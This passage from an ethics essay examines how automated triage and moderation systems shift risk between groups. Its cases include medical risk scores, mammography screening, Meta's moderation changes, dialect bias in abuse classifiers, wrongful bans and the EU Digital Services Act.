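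The white patients who would have lost places could object that they were worse off, but they were healthier than the people who would have replaced them. The corrected selection would have reached more illness with the same number of nurses, so hospitals did not have to choose between less total harm and more equality. They had measured total harm badly, and the old ranking looked efficient mostly because it counted money instead of illness.

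Later in 2019, New York's regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary made the program, to show that it was not discriminatory or stop using it. Other medical formulas also changed. American laboratories had long used an equation that made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of white patients with the same test result, which could delay their entry to the transplant queue. From January 2023, transplant hospitals had to correct the waiting times of those affected. By March 2024, the Associated Press reported, more than 14,000 Black patients had been credited with an average of two more years of waiting time. The patients they overtook then had longer to wait, but had been ahead only because of the faulty equation.

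### A randomised trial in child protection

Comparing old and new rankings on past data can't show what people will do with a score. *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) tested this with a randomized trial in Colorado. Child-protection workers there receive more reports of possible abuse or neglect than they can investigate, so teams decide which to pursue. An algorithm estimated each child's risk from official records, and the trial randomized whether the team saw the score.

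The trial covered almost 4,700 children. Hospital treatment for injuries was about 30 percent less common among children whose teams could see the score, and racial gaps also narrowed. Both total harm and inequality therefore seem to have fallen. Because the trial randomly assigned which teams saw the scores, it provides stronger evidence than the before-and-after figures for livers.

The teams considered more than the scores when deciding which children to investigate. Their notes suggest that once they had the software's estimate, they paid more attention to details of the report that the estimate left out. An agency that let the same software decide alone could get quite different results. The trial also involved one agency and an uncommon outcome, so the true reduction in injuries could be much smaller or larger than 30 percent.

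In child-protection triage, unlike liver allocation, moving up the list can also harm a family, which may face an unwarranted investigation and, in the worst case, lose a child. Grimon and Mills's result is encouraging because fewer children were injured and racial gaps did not widen, but an assessor would still need to count the families the agency investigated without good reason.

### Missed cancers in breast screening

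Software can also ration radiologists' attention. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening, software rated each woman's mammogram for signs of cancer. One radiologist read most of the low-risk scans, and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. The software cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

The worry is that a woman with an unusual cancer would get one reader instead of two and go home with a false all-clear. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) followed about 106,000 women to see how many developed cancer between screening rounds.

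| | With software | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found between rounds | 82 | 93 |
| Rate per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening missed | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference between 82 and 93 could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a substantial increase. Screening with the software also found a larger share of cancers across age groups and levels of breast density, including in dense tissue, which can hide tumours. The trial showed no sign that the software improved the average by missing more cancers in older women or women with dense breasts.

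The trial didn't record race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether the software shifted risk along those lines. Even with that information, small groups would have been hard to assess, because we would expect only one or two of the 82 cancers in a minority that made up 2 percent of the women. A hospital could learn more by running the software on stored scans from women in such a minority whose diagnoses the hospital already knows. It could then set a limit on missed cancers for each group, as in the minimax methods described earlier.

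### American and European rules

A 2024 US rule under the Affordable Care Act forbids hospitals and insurers that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients' care. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

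That duty to search would not have covered the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the program didn't use race as an input. The general ban could still apply, but a hospital that didn't compare results for Black and white patients would be unlikely to notice the problem. Enforcement may also be weak. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a protected group.

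The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the software before hospitals use it. It classes systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk, along with many AI medical devices. Makers of high-risk systems must check training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias. The duties on triage systems were originally to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

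Neither approach sets a limit on how many extra missed cases in one group would be acceptable in return for fewer overall. British equality law comes closer to addressing this trade-off for age. A public service may treat people differently because of their age if this is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, but it has no such defence for treating them worse because of their race. Saving lives is clearly a legitimate aim, and whether the liver score is a proportionate way of doing so depends on whether a fairer formula would save nearly as many.

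### Losing a place in the queue

Suppose a new ranking affects 100 younger and 100 older patients. It raises deaths among the younger from 5 to 7 and lowers deaths among the older from 15 to 10. A younger patient who dies loses 40 years of life, and an older one loses 10.

| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 20 | 17 |
| Total years of life lost | 350 | 380 |
| Each younger patient's expected loss | 2 years | 2.8 years |
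| Each older patient's expected loss | 1.5 years | 1 year |

An aggregative assessor who counts deaths should choose the new ranking, while one who counts years of life lost should keep the old one. Priority weights would favour the younger patients further, since someone who dies at 30 has had less life than someone who dies at 65. Limited aggregation would change little, because everyone in the queue has a claim serious enough to count. None of these views distinguishes between losing a place in the queue and being put in danger. On all of them, a liver patient and a cyclist lose equally if each faces an extra 2 percent chance of death and would lose the same number of years.

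Ex ante contractualists also need to decide whether to count deaths or years of life lost. The new ranking cuts each older patient's risk of death by 5 percentage points and raises each younger patient's by 2, so the older patients have the stronger complaint if all deaths count equally. If years of life count, the younger patients have the stronger complaint, because each loses 0.8 expected years while each older patient gains 0.5. An ex post contractualist who counts years would also side with the younger patients, because someone among them loses 40 years.

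Officials could reply that age is different from race because people who live long enough belong to both the younger and older groups. Before anyone falls ill, a ranking that helps older patients might be in everyone's interest, especially if liver disease is more common later in life. That is a good argument to make to a healthy 20-year-old, but it is little comfort to someone who is already ill at 30 and may never reach the age at which the ranking would help. It does not defend a program that underestimates how ill Black patients are.

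On rights-based views, losing a place is usually easier to justify than being endangered. Liver disease kills the patient who doesn't get a transplant, while the health service at most allows the death. The cyclist, by contrast, was safe until someone sent a car towards her. Nobody has a right to a particular donor's liver, so the service also takes nothing from a patient by giving that liver to someone who needs it more.

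Patients have a claim to fair consideration. A hospital wrongs a Black patient if it ranks her lower because it has spent less on people like her, even if nobody dies and she would not have reached the front of the queue under a fair ranking. A lottery would be a poor substitute for correcting a faulty score, but it can respect equal claims when there is no good reason to prefer one person over another. This is one argument for the liver scheme's random share for variant syndromes.

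Some triage errors do put people in danger. If the software wrongly rates a woman's mammogram as low-risk, she may ignore a lump she would otherwise have asked a doctor about. If an emergency department sends home a patient with chest pain, he may stop looking for help elsewhere. These patients have lost more than their turn to someone in greater need, because they relied on what the hospital told them. The hospital owes them much the same justification that a car company owes a cyclist.

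## Judging automated content moderation

Social media platforms could leave every post up, whereas triage software has to disappoint some patients because there isn't enough care for everyone. Platforms remove some posts to protect other users, but their moderation software sometimes misses threats and abuse, which hurts the targets, and sometimes deletes harmless posts, which hurts the people who wrote them.

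### How a threshold divides the mistakes

Moderation software usually includes a *classifier*, a program that scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. The platform removes every post that scores above a chosen threshold. With a higher threshold, it removes fewer harmless posts but leaves more harmful ones up.

Suppose people write a million posts, 1 percent of them harmful, and a tenth of both the harmful and the harmless posts are in a minority dialect. At the middle of three possible thresholds, the software wrongly removes 1.5 percent of harmless posts in the dialect and 0.5 percent of other harmless posts.

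| Threshold | Harmful posts left up | Harmless posts removed, dialect | Harmless posts removed, others | Harmless posts removed, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 594 | 1,782 | 2,376 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 1,485 | 4,455 | 5,940 |
| Low | 1,000 | 2,970 | 8,910 | 11,880 |

At the middle threshold, dialect writers produce a tenth of the posts but suffer a quarter of the wrongful removals (1,485 of 5,940). Their share of wrongful removals is the same at the other thresholds because, in this example, the software is always three times as likely to misjudge a harmless post in the dialect as any other harmless post. The platform therefore cannot correct the imbalance by moving the threshold for everyone.

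Whether the software shifts risk depends on the baseline. Suppose human moderators used to miss 4,000 harmful posts and wrongly remove 0.6 percent of harmless ones, whether or not they were written in the dialect. That rate would mean 5,940 wrongful removals, 594 of them in the dialect. Switching to the software at the middle threshold would halve the number of harmful posts left up and leave the total of wrongful removals unchanged, but dialect writers would lose 891 more harmless posts and everyone else would lose 891 fewer.

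Dialect writers might benefit too. If half of all harmful posts targeted them, they would face 1,000 fewer. A dialect writer may therefore get more protection from abuse along with less freedom to speak, whereas the invented city's cyclists get nothing in return for their added danger. But the two effects may fall on different dialect writers, since the people who post most are not always the ones who get the most abuse.

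### How software learns to misread a dialect

In 2019 two research teams found this kind of bias in software trained to detect abuse on Twitter. People had labelled tweets as abusive or harmless, and classifiers learned which words and phrases went with each label. For *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets. The classifiers from all five sets flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

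One team compared how often the classifiers flagged each dialect, which does not by itself show how many flags were mistakes. The other team, Sap and colleagues, also examined the labels. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, they found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. Presumably, some of the original labellers had misread harmless tweets, and the models had reproduced their errors.

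In 2022 Sap and colleagues found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Software trained on such labels would delete more of Black users' harmless posts and leave up more of the abuse they receive.

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) already described a partial remedy, called adversarial training. The classifier learns to detect abuse while making it as hard as possible for a second program to predict a tweet's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it. After this training, it flagged far fewer harmless tweets in African American English and was almost as good at detecting hate speech. If the method works as well on a real platform, it is close to the city's cautious design, because one group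 becomes safer with little harm to anyone else. A platform could also equalise the error rates by deleting more of everyone else's harmless posts, but this levelling down would harm them without making the first group safer.

### Language models as moderators

Platforms are now replacing these classifiers with large language models, which can apply a written rule and should be better at telling an insult from a joke between friends. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) is an audit of how well they do this with reclaimed slurs, insults that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way. It measures how far each model agreed with human judges, using Cohen's kappa:

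*κ* = (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Here *a* is the share of posts on which the model and the humans agreed, and *c* is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Across all the slurs, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. If a model and the humans would agree on half the posts by chance, those scores mean they agreed on 45 and 65 percent.

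The models did best with a slur whose reclaimed use is widespread among dominant groups and worst with language reclaimed in Black communities. Nearly every model had a negative score for the n-word. Models built for moderation were not consistently better than general-purpose ones. Giving a model a definition of reclaimed use sometimes moved its decisions in the right direction but did not make it better at interpreting the post.

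Reclaimed slurs are an especially hard test, so these scores are a poor guide to how language models handle ordinary posts. But *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025) tested open and commercial models on several collections of posts and found that the models also struggled with implicit racial and gender bias and with underrepresented categories.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of this research, cites a warning about an "algorithmic monoculture", in which one dominant model shapes moderation everywhere. If that model misread a person's dialect, that person would have trouble posting on any platform. For now, however, *Policy Over Purpose* suggests that models differ so much that whether a post stays up may depend on which one a platform uses.

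### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, civil society groups complained that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was restricting Palestinian speech, and that antisemitic posts were spreading. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, called for an independent inquiry. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which interviewed staff and affected users, examined individual cases and studied internal data. BSR published its findings, an unusually detailed review of a platform's moderation, in September 2022.

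Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in Israel and Palestine. Its systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which reflect legal obligations, and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR also suspected that the Arabic classifiers made more errors with the Palestinian dialect, and that posts had gone to moderators who did not understand it.

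Meta also appeared to miss more violations in Hebrew, partly because it had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators in the preceding weeks. A Palestinian could therefore have harmless posts removed and also see more Hebrew posts calling for violence against Palestinians. But BSR also found that Meta had left up posts inciting violence against Israelis and had wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

We cannot tell how large the difference was. Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so there was no correct removal rate to compare with Meta's. Missed violations are also harder to count than wrongful removals. BSR considered the internal data too unreliable to publish in detail.

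In its final update on the recommendations, Meta (2025) counted 16 of 21 as fully implemented. Since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand each post's dialect. It declined to track how much hateful content attacks each protected group, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. Without that data, an assessor can't fill in the abuse rows of a before-and-after table.

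### Loosening the rules

In January 2025 Meta changed its policy to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. Its software would still search for illegal and very serious violations, but Meta would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company also raised the thresholds of its automated systems and switched off some that made too many errors. It kept proactively hiding bullying and some other harmful content from teenagers, an example of a separate limit for a vulnerable group.

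Meta publishes estimates of its mistakes and of *prevalence*, the share of views that go to content that breaks a given rule.

| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 10 to 20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% |
| First quarter of 2025 | Number in the US down by half | About 0.09% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
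| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About the same, except during a brief software fault | 0.15–0.16% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Mistakes became less common. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a fall of more than 75 percent in the United States by that quarter. Particle News, which summarises other outlets' stories, reports a global fall of more than 90 percent by the third quarter, when Meta still wrongly removed at least 36.5 million items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram.

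Most of that fall in mistakes must come from Meta removing less content. If Meta had removed as much as before, reducing the share of wrongful removals from 20 percent to 9 percent would have cut the number of mistakes by only a little over half. SMEX, a digital rights group, similarly argued that Meta's early figures showed fewer mistakes partly because the company was looking for fewer violations.

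The prevalence of violent content roughly tripled over the same period, but the policy is only one possible reason. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes much of that quarter's rise to changes in how reviewers label samples, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest rise to real-world events. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first quarter after the policy change.

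These are averages over all users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) instead looked at nearly eight million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the main results. Total comments rose from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, partly because Meta had also begun recommending more political content, so we should look at rates as well as numbers.

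| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per million comments before | Per million comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 818 | 1,357 |
| Hate | 6,900 | Over 30,000 | 3,136 | About 5,400 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,136 | 7,125 |

The number of threats more than quadrupled, but the share of comments that were threats rose by only about 66 percent, and the share that were bullying did not rise. Language models classified the comments with about 79 percent accuracy, so the exact counts are doubtful, although similar errors in both periods would not explain the increase. The study had no comparison group, and American politics also changed a great deal during those months.

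Meta replied that the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025. Both findings could be correct, because a large rise in threats against a few hundred politicians would hardly affect an average over everything people see on Facebook. For the politicians, the number of threats matters more than the rate. Some of the increase came from Meta's decision to show their posts to more people.

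### Replacing human moderators

Meta announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years (Meta, 2026) and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and Meta wanted that share to exceed 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026. TikTok is also cutting human moderators (Elton, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026).

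Meta defends the change by claiming that it reduces harm overall. In its tests, the new systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans and find 10 percent more violations. If those results hold, people on both sides of the threshold benefit on average. But the change could still shift risk onto some of them. In the invented example, if wrongful removals doubled for dialect writers and fell by a quarter for everyone else, they would still fall by about 13 percent overall.

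Some of Meta's staff suspect the benefits are uneven. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* the software has trouble with nuance, especially outside English, and that layoffs have left "skeleton teams" to handle hard cases. Staff who may lose their jobs have a reason to be critical, but they also see errors that outsiders do not. Meta could settle the question by publishing its test results for each language.

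In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues present the Oversight Board leaders' view that Meta's plan could bring large benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals, if it meets its goals. Meta says the models can work in 98 percent of the languages people use online. But a model that covers a language can still misread its dialects, and BSR suspected this had happened with Palestinian Arabic.

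### Wrongful bans

Losing an account is much worse than losing a post. 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report on a *New York Times* investigation, describes Camille and Calvin Hanson, who taught English online to nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta accused them of fraud and marked their accounts for deletion. It rejected their appeal a week later and did not allow another. Calvin Hanson compared it to someone closing down your shop. A Meta spokesman replied that older AI tools, not the new ones, had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about.

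*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, that recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The count may have risen simply because the group became better known, so it is weak evidence of how fast bans are increasing. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports critics' claims that bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Meta denies any political bias, and nobody outside the company has the figures to check.

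Bans can turn a moderate difference in error rates into a much larger difference in who loses an account. Suppose a platform closes an account after five strikes in a year, and each person writes 200 harmless posts in that time. If the software wrongly removes 0.5 percent of most people's posts but 1.5 percent of dialect writers' posts, and each error is independent, about 0.4 percent of most people and 18 percent of dialect writers lose their accounts. Tripling the error rate makes losing an account about 50 times as likely.

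BSR found that false strikes accumulated in May 2021 and reduced the reach of people's later posts. An assessor should therefore count deleted posts, bans and other penalties separately for each group.

### Who looks at the worst posts

Human moderators see cruelty all day, and some become ill. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. Meta has also used low-paid moderators in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama. In *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, Heer (2026) quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who says we disapprove when moderation traumatises people but complain about lost jobs and accountability when software does the work.

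Automated moderation still requires people to look at disturbing material, both to label training examples and to check the software's decisions. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earning less than $2 an hour had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. Labelling a fixed set of examples probably exposes fewer people than reading every reported post for years, so total psychological harm may well fall. But some of the harm may shift to new labellers, perhaps in a poorer country and with less support.

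Moderators who remain after automation may see worse posts than before. Meta began using language models in 2025 to remove harmless posts from its review queues, and it plans to reserve human reviewers for the hardest cases. Suppose 1,000 moderators each see 20 disturbing posts a day, and software then takes over most of the reviewing, leaving 100 moderators who each see 100 disturbing posts a day. Total daily exposure falls from 20,000 to 10,000, but exposure for each remaining moderator rises fivefold. A company could limit the number each person sees, or blur images and mute sound by default. Moderators agree to do this work, unlike pedestrians exposed to risk from robotaxis, but signing a contract for lack of other jobs is weak evidence of consent to trauma.

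### Weighing silence against abuse

Any platform that sets a threshold is making some comparison between deleted jokes and death threats left up, even though it can seem impossible to say how many of the first are as bad as one of the second. In the invented example, lowering the threshold from high to middle removes 2,000 more harmful posts and 3,564 more harmless ones. Lowering it again, from middle to low, removes another 1,000 harmful posts and 5,940 harmless ones. A company that chooses the middle threshold is acting as if leaving up a harmful post were between 1.8 and 5.9 times as bad as deleting a harmless one.

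One way to justify a figure is to compare how much speech is lost through each error. ASIS International notes that in 2019 Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, defended rules against harassment as a protection for speech, because intimidation can frighten people into silence. If one harassed woman leaves a platform where she would have written 500 posts, more speech is lost than through 100 wrongful removals.

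Counting lost posts captures only part of the harm. A death threat is frightening even to someone who keeps posting. A wrongful removal can humiliate people as well as silence them, particularly if the platform accuses them of hatred because of how their community talks. An artist suing Meta for deleting her Instagram account says she lost her archive, her audience and her professional visibility (Dawson, 2026, *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*).

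We can still rank clear cases without an exact scale. A credible death threat is worse than a deleted joke, and the loss of someone's livelihood is worse than a mild insult. A platform can therefore set a low threshold for removing threats and a high one for removing rude posts. Meta describes its 2025 policy roughly this way, but CCDH found that the company had cut back its automatic search for incitement to violence as well as for bullying and hateful conduct. The case for allowing more speech does not justify searching less for incitement, unless the software was deleting many harmless posts as threats.

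### Appeals and the Digital Services Act

An appeal can restore a post and cancel the strike that came with it, but only for people who know how to appeal and think it worth the trouble. Suppose half of the other writers in the example appeal, but only a quarter of the dialect writers do, and every appeal succeeds. The number of wrongful removals still in place falls from 5,940 to about 3,340, but the dialect writers' share of them rises from a quarter to a third. Appeals also come after the post has been removed, and a post about a protest may be useless a week later.

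People who appeal a ban need a competent judge. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they often have to appeal to more AI. In September 2026, Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, a Toronto woman whose Facebook profile was 20 years old, and rejected her appeal within minutes (SmarterArticles, *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal*, 2026). Meta's Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about how the company handles bans (Bell, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, 2026).

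The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights by requiring platforms to explain why they removed a post or closed an account and to offer a free internal appeal. Qualified staff must supervise these appeals, and software may not decide them alone. Users can then take the dispute to an independent body, though its decision is not binding. The Hansons live in Portugal, so if software alone rejected their appeal, Meta broke the rules. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeal process did not let users properly explain their side or provide evidence.

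The Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks their services create, and to reduce them. They must consider both the spread of illegal content and the effects on free expression and discrimination, so a company can't choose to report on only one kind of error. Independent auditors check their compliance, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

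But companies write these assessments themselves, and the Act sets no limit on how much worse off one group may be. Large platforms must report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. These reports would reveal a problem with moderation in Maltese, but not in Arabic or a minority dialect of English.

A better remedy would not depend on who complains. A platform could regularly have fluent speakers review a random sample of removed posts in each language and dialect, then restore the harmless ones and cancel the resulting strikes. It could also have them review a random sample of the posts it left up, to see which groups' abuse it misses.

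### How the ethical views apply

In the invented example, someone who simply adds up harms should prefer the software at the middle threshold to the human moderators, because it leaves up 2,000 fewer harmful posts and makes the same number of wrongful removals. Counting bans could change this, because repeated errors against the same people do more damage than the same number of errors spread widely. Giving extra weight to dialect writers would also favour a higher threshold. If each wrongful removal of their posts counted double, a harmful post would have to be at least 2.2 times as bad as an ordinary wrongful removal, instead of 1.8 times, to justify the middle threshold over the high one. Under limited aggregation, deleted jokes could not together outweigh a credible death threat, but bans that destroy people's livelihoods might still count.

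Ex ante contractualists compare one person's prospects with another's. A dialect writer with 200 harmless posts a year can expect to lose three under the software, compared with 1.2 under human moderators. Someone who regularly receives threats may have a much stronger complaint against keeping the human moderators. But if the platform could correct the bias with as little loss of accuracy as Xia and colleagues did, the threatened person would lose almost nothing, and the dialect writers would have the stronger complaint against leaving the software uncorrected.

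On the ex post view, we compare the worst harms that people actually suffer, such as a violent attack after a threat that the software missed, or the collapse of a family business after a wrongful ban. The attack is worse, so this view favours searching hard for threats. It gives much less support to deleting mild insults at the risk of closing innocent people's accounts.

Rights theorists could distinguish between what a platform does and what it allows. Meta itself deletes a harmless post, whereas another user writes the abuse that Meta fails to remove. This distinction seems to favour leaving more posts up. But a platform does more than allow speech when it recommends posts to strangers, so it shares responsibility when its recommendations expose politicians to more threats.

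The right to equal treatment is harder to set aside. Nobody has a right to an audience on a private platform, but a company wrongs people if it knows that its software mistakes their dialect for abuse and doesn't fix the problem when it could. It still wrongs them if the software makes fewer mistakes with everyone else's posts.
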